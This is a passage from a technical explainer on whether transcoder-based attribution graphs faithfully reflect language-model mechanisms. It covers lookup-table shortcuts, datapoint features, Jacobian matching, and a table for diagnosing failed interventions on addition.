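The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 for true or −1 for false. It computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and also exactly one of c and d is true:

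(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Four neurons in the first layer compute the XORs. One of them computes ReLU(a − b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 if a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. The other three neurons cover b without a, c without d, and d without c. In the second layer, a single neuron adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again. It is active only if both halves are true, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while one true half gives 1 − 1 = 0.

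With enough pressure towards sparsity, a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduces both layers perfectly but never activates a feature in the second layer. It replaces the model's two-step calculation with a lookup table. Each of four first-layer features activates for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and writes the final answer directly into the second layer's output.

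Blocking the first layer's results before they reach the second exposes the difference between the two models. The underlying model can no longer compute the answer, but the CLT replacement model still can, because it never depended on those results.

The incentive comes from how training enforces sparsity. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, because the penalty depends on the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of norm 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated norm of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one of those vectors would have a total norm of 4. In transcoders that only limit the number of active features, writing to more layers adds no penalty.

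How often this happens in real language models is less clear, because nobody knows their true mechanisms. The paper offers preliminary evidence that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes yield sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour. One example is the MIT software licence, whose text Gemma-2-2B has memorised. The CLT graph looks like pure lookup from the words of the licence, while the per-layer graph has general features for lists of verbs, which also work in an invented licence. This favours the per-layer graph, at least for those features. But per-layer transcoders can also be wrong, and a model may use a lookup table for text it has memorised.

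I think a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions, and that the CLT in the toy example fails by this standard. It gives the right output for every input, but the purpose of a traced circuit is to predict the effects of interventions, and the toy CLT gets those wrong.

The most direct remedy would be to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. In an informal test on Qwen-3, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Other proposals would let features write only to the next few layers, or would add a training term that encourages features to track the activity of the model's own neurons. Restricting features to nearby layers would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but a CLT could still merge steps within the permitted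 range.

### The same outputs from a different function

Per-layer transcoders can go wrong too, because they may reproduce an MLP's outputs while computing them differently. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that if a substitute is tested only on whether its outputs match the original's, any two mechanisms with the same outputs pass equally well, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

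For example, a program that adds by carrying the one and a program that adds by combining a last digit with a rough total can both solve all 10,000 problems. Their answers would be identical, but an intervention such as the carry test described earlier can distinguish them.

A transcoder must reproduce the output of every layer, not just the final answer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, compares this requirement to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms can sort a list, but if two have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. The requirement narrows the possibilities, but Olah constructs a case in which a transcoder still finds a different function within a single layer.

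The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It can do this with two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input in the training data, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises the whole pattern and writes out the whole answer. Olah calls this a datapoint feature, and it has no counterpart in the original model.

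On the repeated input the feature is exactly right, and it saves activity, because one feature does the work of three. The trouble starts when the input changes. Suppose the feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three places, with no other feature active:

| Input | Original model | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, so (1, 1, 1) |
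| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.5 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, so (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

Lowering one number should affect only one output, but in the transcoder it affects all three. The same kind of error would occur in addition if the transcoder had a single feature for a familiar sum, such as 25 + 25 = 50, while the model computed the last digit and the magnitude separately. An intervention on the last digit would lower the whole feature, so one would expect from the graph that the tens digit would be disrupted too, but in the model it would not be.

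Datapoint features form when the product of data repetition and sparsity pressure is high enough. Ameisen and colleagues suggest reducing reconstruction errors by training the replacement model further on the kind of data one wants to study, but this risks creating such features. For addition, it could mean going over the same 10,000 sums many times, which seems very similar to the conditions under which Olah's transcoder started to memorise.

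Olah proposes to compare how the two functions respond to small changes, in addition to comparing their outputs. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. On the repeated input, the original model's Jacobian has nonzero entries only where an input affects its own output. The datapoint feature fills in the entries between the three inputs as well. Training can penalise the difference:

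‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing the full tables for a large model would take a great deal of compute, but comparing how the replacement model and the underlying model respond to small random changes gives an estimate of the penalty with little compute. In the toy model, adding the penalty removed the datapoint feature and left the other features slightly distorted.

Olah lists some difficulties with this remedy. A transcoder might match the Jacobian in an unintended way, by using features that have large weights but are barely active, which would change its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will include small side effects that the transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it, so it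 shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

More recent evidence from real models suggests that such disagreement is common. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared transcoders' Jacobians with those of the MLPs they imitate. Agreement was fairly good for features that match individual neurons and much weaker for the rest. On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons in each late layer, without any training, gave a Jacobian at least as close to the original MLP's as the full transcoder's was.

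The features that don't match neurons also depend heavily on the random starting point of training. When the study retrained transcoders with about 256,000 features from different starting points, only about 20,000 features had a close counterpart in another run, and about 12,600 of these matched a neuron. It is hard to argue that a feature is part of the model if it appears in one run but not in the next. It could still be a usable summary of several parts, and many such features respond to something a person can describe.

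For addition in Llama, this is a reason to trust the 63 features that match neurons more than the other 24. It also suggests training a second transcoder, tracing the same sum, and checking whether a feature with the same operand plot appears. The study reports that steering training can make the remaining features combinations of a few neurons, with little loss in reconstruction quality. That looks promising for arithmetic, but no one has yet published a test of whether it improves predictions about interventions on addition.

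### A mechanism that was already known

Most of these problems are hard to detect because nobody knows what the underlying model does. Goodfire's test on GPT-2 Small, described earlier, is an exception because other researchers had already worked out part of how the model chooses an end year for a war that began in 1711. Particular MLP neurons raise the scores of years after 11 and lower the scores of earlier ones. The dividing line changes with the starting year.

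Goodfire's CLT had about 590,000 features, with 79 active on average. Its token accuracy was 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. The graph for the 1711 prompt had many features that carry information from the starting year to the position of the answer. The most influential ones favoured later years, as the known neurons do. Goodfire also unexpectedly found features for whether a number is odd or even.

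Several of the features lacked a dividing line that moved with the starting year. One of the strongest, mentioned earlier, favours numbers above 60 whatever the starting year. This helps after 1711, because all those numbers are later years, but after 1790 it would wrongly promote 62. A graph of the 1711 prompt does not show this error, and suppressing the feature on that prompt would probably have confirmed its label.

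Goodfire's result doesn't prove that the CLT is unfaithful. Another feature had an effect only for starting years from about 6 to 14 and promoted numbers up to about 30. There may be many such features for other ranges, and together they could reproduce the moving line even though no single feature does. The known neurons also came from statistics over many prompts, whereas Goodfire picked its features from a single prompt. Settling this would require suppressing the features for many starting years and comparing the results with those of suppressing the neurons.

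The same could easily happen with 36+59. A feature that always promotes answers in the nineties would look just like a magnitude feature on this prompt, but on 16+29 it would push towards the wrong answer. Testing on the held-out sums described earlier would reveal this.

### From a symptom to its cause

The causes have overlapping symptoms, so a failed intervention seldom immediately reveals which one is responsible. The table lists the most likely causes and a test that would help distinguish them.

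| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the answer | The patched range ends too late; another route runs through error nodes; an inactive feature switched on and compensated | See how far the change got. If "sum = _5" fell but the answer stayed at 95, look for newly active features. If only _6 + _9 fell, try an earlier end layer |
| Right direction but too weak | The supernode is incomplete; error nodes carry part of the signal; the CLT feature also writes after the range | Add features with the same operand plot, and check whether the effect grows in proportion |
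| Wrong digit, such as 91 for 92 | The expected digit did not come from the graph; a different lookup-table feature switched on; a label is wrong | List the lookup-table features that are active after the intervention, then inject one with a known result |
| Both pathways disturbed | Normalisation rescaled everything; attention moved; the supernode includes magnitude features; the pathways really are connected | Repeat with a smaller factor, then with attention and normalisation frozen |
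| Effect only at large factors | The supernode carries little of the signal; a backup has to be overwhelmed; the size of the change does the damage | Use a larger supernode at 0 and −1, and compare with random features that change the residual stream equally |

The answer was 91 instead of the expected 92, but the 92 came from a guess about the answer 98, not from the graph. Checking that a failed prediction followed from the graph should come before looking for a fault in the replacement model.

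If both pathways fall, the quickest way to find the cause is to freeze normalisation and attention one at a time. If freezing normalisation restores the magnitude path, the disturbance came from a change in scale. If freezing attention restores it, the "=" sign was attending less to the operands. If the path still falls with both frozen and a small intervention factor, the graph is probably missing a connection.

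### What a mismatch refutes

A prediction such as "this swap gives 93" assumes that the arrows and labels are right, that no other route supplies the old digit, and that the linear approximation holds for a change of this size. If Haiku answers 95, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the answer alone doesn't show which.

An arrow is in doubt if its source changes as intended but its target does not respond. As explained earlier, a single arrow will almost certainly pass this test when attention is frozen, so in practice the test applies to chains of arrows. If the activation of _6 + _9 falls but the later features that "sum = _5" feeds stay the same, then Haiku's MLPs do not pass on the change as the transcoder does.

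Intervening on a mislabeled feature has a clear and repeatable effect, but not the one its name implies. If injecting _4 + _9 gives answers ending in 4 instead of 3 on twenty different sums, the researcher should rename the feature before changing any arrows.

When the traced path responds as expected but the answer doesn't change, the graph is incomplete. The error nodes may contain a second route to the last digit, or a backup feature may have switched on. The traced path may still be real, but the result refutes the stronger claim that Haiku gets its last digit only by this path.

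The mildest possibility is that the graph is accurate for small changes and the researcher made a large one. To find out, one can compare predicted and measured effects at several steering factors. In this invented example, the graph implies that "sum = _5" loses 0.2 units at a factor of 0.9 and 2 units at a factor of 0:

| Steering factor on _6 + _9 | Loss implied by the graph | Haiku, if only the large change fails | Haiku, if the response is wrong from the start |
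|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both versions of Haiku lose 0.8 units at a factor of 0, so a researcher who only removed the feature could not distinguish them, but they differ at a factor of 0.9. If the loss there matched the graph's prediction, the graph would describe how Haiku responds near its normal state, and the approximation would break down farther away. If the loss were 0, the transcoder would respond differently from Haiku even to a small change, and comparing Jacobians would detect this mismatch.

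Blaming the linear approximation for a failed prediction is justified only if someone has made a small intervention and found that the graph predicted its effect. Without that test, researchers could explain away any failure this way and keep every arrow and label in the graph.
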